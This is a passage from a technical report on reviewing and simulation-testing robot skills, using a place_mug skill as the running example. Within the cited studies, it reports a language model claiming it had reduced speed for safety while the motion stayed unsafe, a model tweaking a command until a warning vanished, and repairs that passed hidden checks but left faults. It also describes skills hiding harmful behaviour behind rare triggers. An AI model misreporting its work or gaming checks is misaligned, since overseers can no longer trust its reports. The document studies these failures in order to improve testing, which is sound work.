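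Their checker, also called Phys, guesses units from variable names as well. Its warnings can be valid without indicating a bug. Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, in *Is it a Bug?*, ran it on 970 C++ files and examined the 180 mismatches it reported in 115 of them. Some were mistakes, such as a typing error that assigned an angle to a field for turning speed, which could make a heavy robot turn sharply. Others were deliberate. Code for robots with two driven wheels routinely adds a forward speed in m/s to a turning speed in rad/s, and the robot drives correctly. Canelas and colleagues warn that developers lose trust in a tool that keeps flagging such code.

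They also found mismatches that do no harm at first. One program used a single constant, 0.1, to limit both forward and turning speed, so anyone who later raised one limit would unknowingly raise the other. If place_mug uses one constant, 0.1, as both a height and a speed, its reviewer should ask for two constants.

A unit checker may still miss line 7 because the number 90 has no unit attached. It also doesn't catch frame errors, since a coordinate in the wrong frame is still in metres. One remedy for frame errors is a pose type that includes the name of its frame, so that `move_to` can convert the pose or reject it. This fails if the skill's author writes the wrong frame name.

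The last automatic check covers the skill's connections to the rest of the robot. ROS nodes exchange messages over named channels called topics, and each name is only a string of text. If a skill subscribes to `/gripper/force` while the gripper publishes on `/gripper/forces`, both programs build and start, but the skill receives none of those messages. Similarly, a node that reads a misspelt parameter may get a default value without warning. A configuration checker can compare every name in the skill with the names defined in the other nodes and configuration files.

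Even with correct names, the parts may not work together. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) separates faults in how ROS components interact with each other from faults in how they interact with hardware or the environment. For the first kind, it advises developers to look at how the nodes connect and how they use interfaces and executors, the part of ROS that controls when each piece of node code runs. A reviewer who reads only place_mug won't find a fault in how another node schedules its force readings.

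### Reading against the contract

The next reviewer should go through the contract clause by clause and look for the line that implements each one. In place_mug, no line implements the timeout or checks that the mug's base rests on the shelf before the gripper opens. A reviewer who only reads the code from top to bottom can easily miss these omissions, because the fourteen lines it does contain all look reasonable.

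To check coordinates, the reviewer picks a number, finds out where it came from, and follows it to the primitive that uses it. The 0.12 on line 7 came from the shelf's dimensions but is passed to a function that takes coordinates in the base frame. A sketch of the arm and shelf helps because it shows the two candidate points in obviously different places.

Every remaining constant should have a stated source, because simulation tests may not expose a faulty one. In *ROBODX*, Dan (2026) injected faults into a simulated robot's navigation software and asked language models to repair it. Some faults caused no failure in the hidden test missions unless another fault was also present. In one task, a speed cap had been deleted, but the robot still completed every mission as long as its steering was correct. Timeouts and safety stops likewise do nothing until something else goes wrong.

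On 50 tasks with two faults each, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 49 repairs that passed every hidden check, but only 17 of them removed both faults. All the remaining faults were quiet, and more than half were constants whose correct values the documentation did not state. Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 passing repairs when the documentation gave the correct form of every quiet fault, and in 3 of 30 when it did not. The two groups of tasks may differ in other ways, and Dan studied repair rather than review. Still, a reviewer faces the same problem with the 0.05 on line 10, because nobody can tell that the value is wrong without knowing where the fingers should hold the mug.

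The table sets out who or what could find each planted fault.

| Fault in place_mug | Automatic check | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored result of `grasp` (line 4) | Finds it, given a rule that skills must use the result | Decides what the arm should do after a missed grasp |
| Degrees for radians (line 7) | Finds it with a range limit or an angle type | Recognises 90 as a right angle |
| Shelf coordinates used as base coordinates (line 7) | Finds it only if poses include a correct frame name | Follows the number to its source |
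| No time limit (line 10) | Finds it, given a rule about loops | Checks the limit against the 45 s in the contract |
| Release before contact (line 13) | Finds it only if someone wrote an ordering rule | Notices that no line tests the success condition |

Neither method can answer questions about the physical world. The code doesn't show whether `camera.find` confuses a mug with a bowl, whether `grasp` returns True when the fingers have caught only a tea towel, or whether a 5 mm step overshoots on this particular arm. If `grasp` calls a learned policy, the code shows only the call. A reviewer should write these questions down and pass them to whoever plans the simulated and physical tests.

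### The defects robot software contains

A review procedure should target the defects that occur in practice. ROBUST is a collection of 221 bugs from ROS projects, classified by the kind of fault behind them. A bug can belong to several classes, so the counts below add up to more than 221.

| Class of fault in ROBUST | Bugs | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| General programming | 123 | Wrong operator, careless copying, missing input check |
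| Build and deployment | 77 | Missing dependency |
| Evolution | 37 | One component changed and the others did not follow |
| Run-time configuration | 28 | Wrong parameter or topic name |
| Concurrency | 20 | Two processes use shared data without coordination |
| Models of the robot or world | 20 | Wrong frame conversion, unit or mass |
| System and hardware | 8 | Crash after someone unplugs a cable |

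The frame and angle faults in place_mug would count as faults in models of the robot or world, which are involved in only 9% of these bugs. Ordinary programming faults are involved in more than half. A reviewer who knows robotics but skims the loops and conditions would therefore often look in the wrong place. The rarer faults can have odd effects, though. An error in a parameter name made one robot report its position as (x, x, x) instead of (x, y, z).

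More than half of the fixes in ROBUST changed at most 12 lines, and 64% changed a single file. The median fix in *Robo-SWE* (2026), a set of repair tasks taken from robot software repositories, changes 30 lines in two files. A small fix is easy to review once someone has proposed it, but the original fault can still be hard to find because the reviewer of a new skill doesn't know which lines to suspect. Developers also rarely wrote tests to record what they had learned. Of 156 fixed ROBUST bugs that had caused failures at start-up or while the robot was running, only 15 had a test included with the fix.

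*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examines newer software, in which learned models control a robot's body. It classifies 885 bugs from 80 projects by cause. The right-hand column covers the 115 bugs that made grasping fail, which are the closest to place_mug.

| Cause | All bugs | Grasping failures |
|---|---|---|
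| Incorrect assignment of a variable | 174 | 22 |
| Missing or misused access control checks | 165 | 28 |
| Misuse of a programming interface | 124 | 24 |
| Causes specific to AI-controlled robots | 118 | 13 |
| Errors in documentation | 92 | 0 |
| Incorrect computation | 77 | 12 |
| Incorrect data structure | 74 | 6 |
| Memory errors | 23 | 3 |
| Concurrency errors | 17 | 7 |
| Other | 21 | 0 |

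Even in these systems, 87% of the bugs had causes that occur in any software, as did 89% of the grasping failures. Incorrect assignments caused 16 of the 42 cases of conflicts and collisions, so an ordinary coding error can have a physical effect. The access control figure is harder to interpret because the study's short definition doesn't make clear whether the category covers only permissions or also missing checks on the robot's state.

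Both collections consist of bugs that somebody noticed and reported, so a faulty timeout that has never been needed would not appear in either. The counts also don't show how many of these bugs a reviewer would have caught.

### How much review catches

Early evidence on code reading was encouraging. In 1976, Michael Fagan described formal inspections at IBM in which small teams prepared separately and then went through a program together. In one example, inspections of the design and code found 82% of the errors discovered during development. That figure excludes errors that nobody found, and few teams now spend as much time on each page of code as the IBM teams did.

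In modern, lightweight code review, a developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code, and a colleague comments on it before approving it. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in 2013. Developers and managers gave finding defects as the main reason for review, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. Many more suggested improvements such as clearer names. Reviewers struggled most to understand the change, which is probably even harder for a robot skill whose effect depends on physical details such as the position of a shelf.

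A search found no controlled study in which people reviewed robot code with known faults. Nobody seems to have measured how often a reviewer would notice the wrong frame on line 7, or whether reading with a contract helps. Researchers could test this with fairly little effort by planting faults in twenty short skills, mixing them with twenty sound ones, and giving half of the reviewers the contracts. Until then, the case for reading against a contract rests on reasoning and on evidence from other software.

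### Faults in model-written skills

Language models make some mistakes that an engineer who tests while writing would seldom submit. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists typical ones. Some programs contain malformed text, such as a number with two decimal points. Others give a command the wrong number of arguments, use a variable before defining it, or tell the robot to navigate before it has started its mapping system. A valid program can also contain an impossible command, such as grasping a cup beyond the arm's reach.

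RoboEval, an earlier benchmark of generated programs for service robots, also separates programs that crash from programs that command the robot to do something it can't. It adds a third category for programs that run to the end without completing the task. These are the most troublesome for a reviewer because the code looks finished and no tool reports an error.

In Nie and colleagues' VeBot system, the model writes in a small command language instead of Python. A compiler checks the program and returns the line and cause of each error, and the model gets up to five rounds to repair it. A second check runs while the robot works. It uses the current map to approve one stretch of the program at a time, and stops at a command that would cause a collision or at a place the map doesn't yet cover. If the place is unmapped, the robot explores before the check resumes.

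In simulation, VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of 35 household tasks with every model tested. Three alternatives that used Python succeeded on fewer than 60%. In 15 tasks on a physical robot, GPT-4o succeeded on 14 with VeBot and on 6 when its code ran without checks. The smallest model, Qwen-8B, succeeded on 12 with VeBot and on 3 without checks.

Nie and colleagues counted a task as a success if the program ran without errors, so a robot could have fetched the wrong object and the task would still have counted as a success. VeBot combines an easier language with better checks and clearer error messages, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer errors of form.

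A check like VeBot's could catch the yaw value in place_mug through its range limit. It would probably miss the wrong frame, because the target on line 7 consists of valid numbers, the arm can reach it, and there may be no obstacle in the way.

In one of the alternatives, the model wrote its own assertions, which are statements that stop the program if a condition is false. Nie and colleagues found that these assertions were often incomplete and missed critical instructions. If the model leaves out the grasp check on line 4, it may well leave out an assertion about the grasp too.

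Generated repairs need the same scrutiny as new skills. *Robo-SWE* reports that GLM-5.3 resolved 43% of its 103 tasks from ROS 2, the current version of the framework, and Kimi K3.1 Pro resolved 39%. A repair that passes the tests can still be wrong, as the speed cap in Dan's experiment showed.

### More code than reviewers can read

A model can write skills faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical director had set a target of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. Total pull request volume grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 changed lines.

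| Review at the company | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an automated reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have been able to review only a fixed amount of code carefully, and most of the additional code got a quick approval or no approval.

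The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and fixes did not cluster after AI-written changes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but note that their measures miss defects nobody reverses or fixes. The company sells customer-support software, where developers can undo a bad change within minutes, but a robot may break something before anyone thinks of reverting the skill. The study also covers only one company, whose developers chose when to adopt AI.

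Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI received no review or comment from anyone but their author. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a much smaller difference in its sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The difference disappeared when the study gave each contributor equal weight. This suggests that a few prolific contributors account for most of the difference, and that AI code doesn't in itself make reviewers careless. Comments per thousand lines fell for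 both kinds of change.

The figures don't establish that over-trust, the belief that generated code is better than it is, explains these results. A reviewer may approve a change without comment because it is sound, because time is short, or because the author is a trusted colleague. None of these studies planted faults to see whether reviewers missed more of them in AI code. Over-trust is still a reasonable worry for skills, since generated code tends to be tidy and well commented, and a comment such as "pose in base frame" is persuasive even when it is false.

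A robot team can limit the review load by deciding which changes a person must always review. For place_mug, these would include any change to a coordinate, a speed, a force limit, or the condition for opening the gripper. Tools could handle changes that affect only log messages. The team could also cap the number of candidates generated each week at what its reviewers can read, although this would sacrifice some of the speed that made generation attractive.

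### Models as reviewers

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, but coverage means only that a tool ran. The study doesn't report how many defects the tools found or how many of their warnings were wrong, and a search found no published detection and false-alarm rates for a model that reviews robot skills.

Evidence from related tasks suggests that models can help review a skill's code. The second model in SimAudit was good at filtering out false reports of defects, but it worked from rendered images, not code. Dan's experiment was closer to code review. In a separate part of it, he withheld the code and asked models to diagnose the robot from measurements, because a model would find a one-line fault just by reading the code. Without the code, Opus named both faults on only 10 of 50 tasks.

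The wording of the request also matters. Opus removed both faults in 17 of 49 passing repairs when Dan's repair prompt included a sentence asking for minimal fixes that address the root cause, and in 24 of 50 when he dropped it. A model reviewer will probably write a better review if asked to list every clause of the contract that no line of code implements than if asked whether place_mug works.

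A team can test its model reviewer on skills with planted faults. Suppose the model flags 16 of 20 faulty skills and 4 of 20 sound ones. Its detection rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from 56% to 94% at 95% confidence. Its false-alarm rate is 20%. If 10 of every 100 new candidates are faulty, at these rates the model correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 sound ones. More than two-thirds of its warnings are then false, and human reviewers may start to ignore them.

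Two reviewers who work separately also allow a rough estimate of what both have missed. If one finds n₁ faults, the other finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the total number of faults is approximately

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m.

Suppose a person finds 6 faults in a set of skills and a model finds 5, with 3 in common. The formula estimates 10 faults in total. Together they have found 8, so about 2 probably remain. The formula assumes that each fault is equally easy to find and that the two reviewers find faults independently. Two models from the same developer are likely to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

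For now, model review makes most sense as an extra step before human review. The model's warnings can direct the human reviewer to particular lines, but until the team has measured what the model misses, a lack of warnings shouldn't shorten the human review.

### Skills that hide harmful behaviour

A skill from an app store, unlike those discussed so far, could come from an author who wants it to do harm, for instance by recording a home or moving dangerously under rare conditions. Such an author will try to make the code look innocent, so methods that catch honest mistakes are much less effective here. The skill may also pass its tests if the harmful part runs only in circumstances they don't include.

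When reviewing a skill, it is better to check what it can do than to guess what its author intended. For example, place_mug needs the arm, the gripper and a camera. It doesn't need the internet, the microphone or the robot's stored maps, so its author should explain any request for them. The robot's software should enforce limits on access while the skill runs, because a reviewer can overlook a disguised request. Unreadable code is a good reason by itself to reject a skill, and so is code that the skill downloads after review.

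Honest mistakes can create similar vulnerabilities. Liao and colleagues attributed 7 of the 885 bugs they studied to leaks of an AI agent's plans, location data or permissions.

The description that comes with a skill also needs review, because in a system such as OpenGo, a misleading description could get the skill called in situations its reviewers never considered. A learned policy is harder to review, because its weights can contain behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, and no one can rule this out by reading them. A store could require the training data and repeat the training itself. Or it could enforce speed, force and workspace limits outside the skill, which, unlike retraining, would still protect people if the review was wrong.

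Approval should apply to one exact version of a skill. The store can compute a fingerprint of the files its reviewers read, and the robot can reject any files with a different fingerprint. Otherwise, an author could submit a harmless place_mug for review and replace it with harmful code after approval.

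## Running the simulation tests

The developer can use simulation to check many of the physical outcomes that code review leaves uncertain, such as whether the mug stays upright after release. The developer first has to decide how much of the robot to simulate, because a more complete simulation takes longer to build and run.

### How much of the robot to simulate

Chur and colleagues describe simulated test environments that range from simple mocks, which return preset values in place of a real component, to detailed physical models. The table lists five levels.

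| Level | What happens | What it could show about place_mug | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | A language model reads the code and describes the result | The arm goes to the tray, then to the shelf | Contact, timing, and anything the model mispredicts |
| Symbolic simulation | The code runs, and each call changes a list of facts | The skill carries on after a missed grasp | Distances and motion |
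| Kinematic simulation | A solver computes the arm's joint angles | The arm can't reach a shelf at 1.4 m | Forces, slipping and toppling |
| Full physics | An engine also computes forces and contacts | The mug tips over after a 2 cm drop | Wrong masses or friction, the real controller |
| Real controller, simulated robot | The robot's own control software drives the simulated arm | The controller ignores a very small step | Real sensors, motors and contacts |

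The first level of testing checks a program without running it. *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation* (Wang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read code for a drone and describe the flight it would produce. The prompt defined the drone's commands, gave rules such as which way each axis points, and included worked examples. A second model compared the description with the task. On 20 tasks of 6 to 19 actions each, the descriptions of correct programs were accurate 97.5% of the time with o3-mini and 100% of the time with o4-mini. The comparison was less reliable, catching 90–92% of the programs that contained an error.

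Describing the flight first seems to help a lot. When a model compared the code directly with the task and its comments guided the repairs, only 33–43% of tasks ended up fully correct in one simulator. With the descriptions, 85–90% did, about as many as when the team ran the code in that simulator. But these drones flew in open air and touched nothing, so the model had to track only position and heading. It would have little basis for predicting whether a mug slips. The prompt can also contain mistakes. One worked example in the published version describes a move along the positive y axis as west, although the prompt's rules define positive y as east. A model that copied this mistake could misdescribe sideways moves in every program it read.

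Symbolic simulation runs the code but replaces the world with a list of facts, such as "the mug is on the tray" and "the gripper is empty". RoboEval uses this method to run each program from several starting states and check the resulting events against logical rules, according to Li and colleagues. Such runs need very little computation, so a developer can try every combination of outcomes, which is eight if three primitives can each succeed or fail. The combinations with a missed grasp would expose the version of `place_mug` that ignores the result of `grasp`. But the list of facts contains no distances, so a mug released at the wrong coordinates may still count as placed.

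Kinematic simulation adds geometry. A solver calculates the joint angles for each target and shows where every part of the arm would be, without computing forces. The simulation would show the faulty place_mug releasing the mug 30 cm in front of the arm instead of over the shelf. Li and colleagues describe a system that runs generated code for ABB arms in the manufacturer's simulator. These runs have exposed unreachable targets and a wrong release height that static checks missed. A purely kinematic model can't show whether a grip is too weak, because the mug stays attached to the gripper regardless.

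A physics engine computes gravity, friction and contact forces in small time steps, so the mug can now slip, tip over or push back against the arm. Someone has to supply the masses and friction values, and Chur and colleagues list friction, deforming materials and sensor noise among the reasons that simulated and real performance differ. Simulating physics also takes time. 299 runs of up to 45 s each can add up to almost four hours of simulated time, although many can run in parallel.

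The last level connects the robot's own control software to the simulated body. Wang and colleagues did this with a simulated quadcopter and PX4, the flight-control software that also ran on their physical drone. For place_mug, such a test might show that the controller smooths its commands and stops the arm late. Tests on factory controllers give some evidence that this level matters. Li and colleagues report that SemaPLC, a system that writes programs for these controllers, and the methods compared with it scored within 10 points of each other on a check of the code's structure. When the programs ran on a live controller, SemaPLC averaged 52 and the other methods 22 to 31. Control software may still run with different timing on a desktop computer than on the robot.

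Developers should run the cheap levels first, since there is no point in simulating friction for a skill that can't reach the shelf.

### Choosing the scenarios

The first scenarios should be ordinary, because a skill that fails them doesn't need a harder test. For place_mug, an ordinary scenario might have a mug in the middle of the tray, an empty shelf at 1.1 m and an arm speed of 0.25 m/s.

The next scenarios test the skill at the limits set in its contract. place_mug has two parameters, so four runs cover every combination of lowest and highest shelf with slowest and fastest arm. The skill should refuse a call with a shelf height of 1.41 m, which is outside the allowed range. Preconditions also have limits to test, such as a free patch of exactly 15 cm by 15 cm. Eight settings with two values each give 256 combinations, but six well-chosen runs can cover every pair of values for any two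 settings. Those runs would expose a fault that depends on two settings but might miss one that depends on three.

A skill may work with perfect components but fail when a sensor or motor malfunctions, so testers also inject faults. The simulator could shift the reported position of the mug by 1 cm, freeze the force reading, drop some camera images or stall the elbow while the arm descends. A stalled elbow would expose the loop with no time limit. In many of these runs the robot should abort cleanly rather than place the mug on the shelf, so fault tests need their own pass conditions and a separate tally. Li and colleagues report that in SEAR, a benchmark for coding agents, a program practised on simulated household tasks succeeded from 94.4% of new starting states but only 66.0% of the time under hidden hardware faults.

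Other faults appear only under heavy load or after the software has run for a long time. Chur and colleagues describe RobTest, a tool that tests single-arm robots while keeping the processor as busy as possible. They also describe endurance tests, which run software for long periods to expose memory leaks and gradual slowdowns. A simple endurance test would call place_mug 500 times without a restart.

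Randomized physics varies properties that the developer doesn't know exactly, such as the mug's mass or how slippery it is. Two fingers that each press with force F can hold a mug of weight W if

2μF ≥ W,

where μ is the coefficient of friction and the arm's acceleration is small enough to ignore. With a grip of 5 N, the 3.4 N mug stays in the fingers only if μ is at least 0.34. If the simulator always uses 0.5, the grip never fails. If each seed instead draws μ evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, the mug slips in about 23% of runs. The range should come from measurements of real mugs, because a range that includes values no mug has will cause sound skills to be rejected.

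Random draws can miss a rare failure. If place_mug fails in 1% of situations, 25 random runs have only a 22% chance of including a failure. A search program looks for failures more directly. For example, it could measure how far the mug ends up from the shelf edge in each run, then change the starting position, shelf height and friction to shrink that distance. A language model can also do the searching. In Gym-Anything for Robotics, an agent tries to break newly built simulations using only legal robot actions. Li and colleagues report that it found a real defect in about three quarters of 25 simulations. Failures found by search are useful for repairs but can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because the search picks difficult situations.

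### Checking how the robot moved

Tests can catch unsafe movements by examining the trace, the time-stamped record of what the robot did during a run. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) introduces five trace checks, called critics, for programs that a language model writes for a UR3e robot arm. Each critic returns OK, Warning or Error, with an explanation and a repair hint.

| Critic | What it measures | What it flags |
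|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | Speed of a point on each link of the arm | Speeds above a recommended or maximum value |
| Collision | Distance between boxes drawn around the gripper and around objects | Boxes that come too close or overlap |
| Gripper pose | Speed and direction of the gripper compared with where its fingers point | Fast movement with the fingers pointing forwards, like a spear |
| Pinch points | Distance between links of the arm | Gaps that could trap a hand |
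| Space use | Volume that the arm moves through | Use of more than half the permitted workspace, or movement outside it |

The joint-speed critic compares each pair of neighbouring time steps. If a point on a link is at position p₁ at time t₁ and at p₂ at time t₂, its speed is

v = ‖p₂ − p₁‖ / (t₂ − t₁).

A point that moves 6 cm in 0.1 s has a speed of 0.6 m/s. That is below the 1 m/s that RoboCritics recommends but above the 0.4 m/s limit for place_mug's gripper, so a team should take its thresholds from the contract. The point's speed is also only an indirect measure of how fast the joint turns. A wrist that spins around its own axis may barely move the chosen point, so the critic could miss a fast spin. The collision critic covers only the gripper, so the arm's elbow could hit the shelf without triggering it.

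A simpler alternative is to put the same rules in the language model's prompt and ask it to check its own code. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks, with up to five attempts at each. With the rules in the prompt, the model stopped after an average of 2.3 attempts, and its programs scored 6.3 out of 10. With critics that examined the trace, it used all five attempts, and its programs scored 7.7. The prompted model often wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety when the motion was still unsafe. Neither approach reliably fixed the pinch points.

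In a study with 18 participants, the nine who had access to the critics wrote higher-scoring programs on two of three tasks (6.8 against 5.6 and 6.7 against 5.4). On the hardest task, the difference could have been chance. The critics also produced the scores, so both experiments show that programs improved by the critics' own standards, which Kim and colleagues did not check against the judgment of robotics experts.

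The repairs also had limits. The model kept adjusting one slow-down command until a speed warning disappeared, without trying a different path. One participant said the automatic fix kept the arm from hitting an object but left it stuck, when the obvious solution was to move over the top. A trace check therefore has to run alongside the success test.

The traces in RoboCritics come from a kinematic solver and contain no forces. Because a critic needs only a trace, a team could apply the same checks to runs in a physics engine. The team could also add checks that contact forces stayed within the 20 N limit and that the mug touched the shelf before the gripper opened.

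### What a row of passes shows

Suppose place_mug passes 25 out of 25 simulated runs. Its true success rate could still be well below 100%. If a skill succeeds with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n passes in a row is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a lower bound:

p = 0.05^(1/n).

A skill with a lower success rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test run. This is called a one-sided 95% bound.

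| Runs without a failure | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% |
| 25 | 88.7% |
| 59 | 95.0% |
| 100 | 97.0% |
| 299 | 99.0% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

After 25 clean runs, a failure rate of one in nine is still plausible. At that rate, a robot that puts away ten mugs a day would fail about once a day. Showing 99% success takes 299 clean runs, and each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about ten times as many runs.

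A single failure in 25 runs lowers the bound to 82.4%, and showing 99% success with one failure allowed takes 473 runs. The developer should fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping when the results look good can make the skill look more reliable than it is. If the developer repairs the skill after a failure, the count restarts at zero because the earlier runs tested a different program.

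The runs also have to be independent. In a deterministic simulator, the same skill with the same seed produces the same rollout. Running one seed 25 times therefore counts as one test, and running five seeds five times each counts as five tests, for which the bound is only 54.9%. Repeating a run is useful for confirming a repair or studying a failure, but it doesn't add evidence about the success rate. This mistake is easy to make in an automated loop. Li and colleagues describe a 123-round attempt at automatic skill discovery in a simulated kitchen. The seeds, the simulator and the agent's memory stayed fixed for a while, and the rollouts were identical for more than a dozen rounds.

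Even 299 independent runs cover only the conditions that the seeds sampled. If every run used a shelf at 1.0 m, the bound doesn't apply to a shelf at 1.4 m. Varying the height only partly solves this. Suppose 1% of the runs use a shelf above 1.35 m, and the skill fails in all of those and no others. Its average success rate is 99%, but it would always fail in a household whose only free shelf is that high. To avoid this, the developer can divide the shelf heights into bands and require a separate set of runs for each. The bound also depends on the judge, since counting a failure as a pass raises the apparent success rate.

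### Picking a winner from many candidates

The calculation above assumes that there is one candidate skill. A language model can easily write twenty, and testing all of them changes what a clean record means. A skill with a true success rate of 90% passes 25 out of 25 runs only 7.2% of the time, because 0.9²⁵ is about 0.072. But if twenty such skills each take their own independent test, the chance that at least one passes every run is

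1 − (1 − 0.072)²⁰ ≈ 77%.

The developer may conclude from the perfect score that the winner is better than the other nineteen, although all twenty are equally good. On 25 new seeds, the winner would again have only a 7.2% chance of a perfect score.

One remedy is to demand more evidence when there are more candidates. For a single skill, 29 clean runs are enough to show 90% success. With twenty candidates, dividing the permitted 5% error by twenty raises this to 57 clean runs each. Another remedy is to pick a winner on one set of seeds and then test only that winner on a held-out set, which played no part in writing or choosing the skill. Held-out seeds gradually become less useful with repeated use, because each new choice then depends on earlier results. ReSkill, for example, tightened its acceptance rule after candidates kept improving on development layouts but not on test layouts.

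If place_mug already has a version in the library, the new version also has to be compared with it. The most efficient way is to run both on the same seeds and count the seeds where their results differ. For example, suppose the current version passes 80 of 100 runs and the new one passes 86. If each version had used its own seeds, a six-point difference could easily be chance. With shared seeds, the details matter:

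| Seeds that only the new version passes | Seeds that only the current version passes | Chance of a split at least this favourable if neither is better |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 3.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16% |

The first row is reasonable evidence of an improvement, while the second might be luck. The paired runs also show which situations got worse. In the second row, ten starting states that used to work now fail. A developer should look at them before replacing the skill, since they might all involve high shelves.

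TinyAstral, another system covered by Li and colleagues, tests each proposed change to its robot software against the current version in about 1,150 pairs of runs. It accepts a change only if there is a statistically clear gain on the tasks that the change targets or affects, and rejects it if there is a clear loss of 2 percentage points or more on the remaining tasks. It adopted 121 of 296 candidates and rejected 142.

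Comparing two versions of a skill on too few runs can lead developers to adopt the worse one. Suppose the current version succeeds 50% of the time and a new one only 40%. With five separate runs of each, the new version comes out ahead 26% of the time, compared with about 7% for 100 runs each. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern in an experiment by Wei and colleagues (2026), in which an agent repeatedly revised the software around another agent. With 100 runs per round and a rule that each revision had to beat the current version, success on held-out tasks rose from 51% to 67%. With five runs per round, it fell to 47%.

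### Evidence that gates help

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that remove a gate and measure the effect. *Skill2Real* (He, Ma et al., 2026) divides skill learning among three language-model agents. A Proposer writes new skills and revises old ones, a Verifier uses simulator state to diagnose failures, and a Governor decides which changes enter the library. The Governor bases each decision on 25 validation rollouts with seeds not used in training. It considers successes, failures, and anything that worked before the change but no longer does.

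| Simulated tasks | Success with the Governor | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90, which the skills were trained on | 62.0% | 40.0% |
| LIBERO-Pro Long, unseen tasks with several steps | 56.3% | 43.0% |

Over the last three rounds, success on the training tasks rose from 53% to 62% with the Governor but stayed near 40% without it. This is consistent with harmful changes cancelling out useful ones in the ungated library.

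However, He and colleagues didn't measure how much results vary between independent training runs, so part of the gap could be due to chance. The version without the Governor also skipped the validation rollouts and therefore used less simulation overall. On a physical UR5e arm, average success rose from 27.5% without skills to 78.75% with them, but the team didn't test the library built without the Governor there.

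RoboBridge, which Li and colleagues also cover, gives similar results for a different kind of library. It stores written procedures and replaces one only when the new version does better on validation seeds. Without that check, success fell from 83% to 69% on one set of altered manipulation tasks and from 94% to 63% on another. Both systems based each decision on a fairly small number of new runs, which seems to be enough to keep out many harmful changes but not to establish a high success rate.

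### When the test is too strict

A gate can also reject nearly everything. Ma and Wu (2026), as Li and colleagues report, tested acceptance rules in a simple simulated pushing task. One rule used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error that holds for any outcome between 0 and 1. For a one-sided 95% bound on n runs, the margin is

ε = √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 25 runs, the margin is 24.5 percentage points, so even if every run succeeds, the lower bound on the success rate is only 75.5%. The exact calculation gives 88.7%. Detecting an improvement of one percentage point would take at least about 15,000 runs, because the margin has to shrink to that size.

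Ma and Wu's Hoeffding rule accepted none of 256 updates, even with 20,000 test runs per stage. A paired rule accepted 229, and no violations of the study's safety condition were observed. The paired rule probably accepted more because many updates were small improvements, which a paired comparison can detect with far fewer runs.

Even the paired rule could hold back learning. With 2,000 runs per stage, a system that used it ended at 59.6% success. A system that accepted every update without a test, but kept practising on earlier demonstrations, reached 100%. The task had one step and was simulated, so a bad update broke nothing, and the result is weak evidence for skipping the test on a physical robot. It does suggest matching the size of the test to the size of the change. A team that can run place_mug only 25 times can expect to catch a version that drops the mug a third of the time, but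 it shouldn't require those runs to prove a two-point improvement.

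## Which defects simulation finds and which it misses

Extra simulated runs help only with defects that the simulator can reproduce. In the 2010s, many roboticists believed that robot bugs appeared only in the field. Two groups tested this belief by taking bugs that developers had already fixed and working out what was needed to trigger each one.

### Known bugs in simulation

In *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?* (2017), Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck and colleagues studied academic navigation software for outdoor robots. They analysed the triggers and effects of a sample of bugs from the development history of one robot, Mana. Most of the bugs would have appeared in a low-fidelity simulation. According to *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, a summary by LAAS-CNRS, the laboratory behind the study, most of the faults did not depend on fine physical detail.

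A year later, in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), Timperley, Afzal and colleagues studied 228 bugs, up from 33 in the earlier sample. The bugs came from ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, planes and ground vehicles. A script searched 29,081 code changes for likely bug fixes and kept 333. Two of the researchers read these independently, and a third person settled their disagreements. For each of the 228 bugs that remained, the researchers judged what a test would need to trigger and detect it, mostly by reading the fix and sometimes by running the faulty version.

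| What the bug depended on | Bugs (of 228) | What a simulated test would need |
|---|---|---|
| A particular configuration | 81 | Runs under many settings |
| Environmental conditions | 22 | Wind, obstacles, unreliable sensors or a person |
| Simultaneous events | 13 | Events that overlap, instead of one command at a time |
| A failure or a restart | 13 | A failure or restart that the tester causes on purpose |
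| Physical hardware | 10 | The real board, or a model of its lights, sounds or memory |

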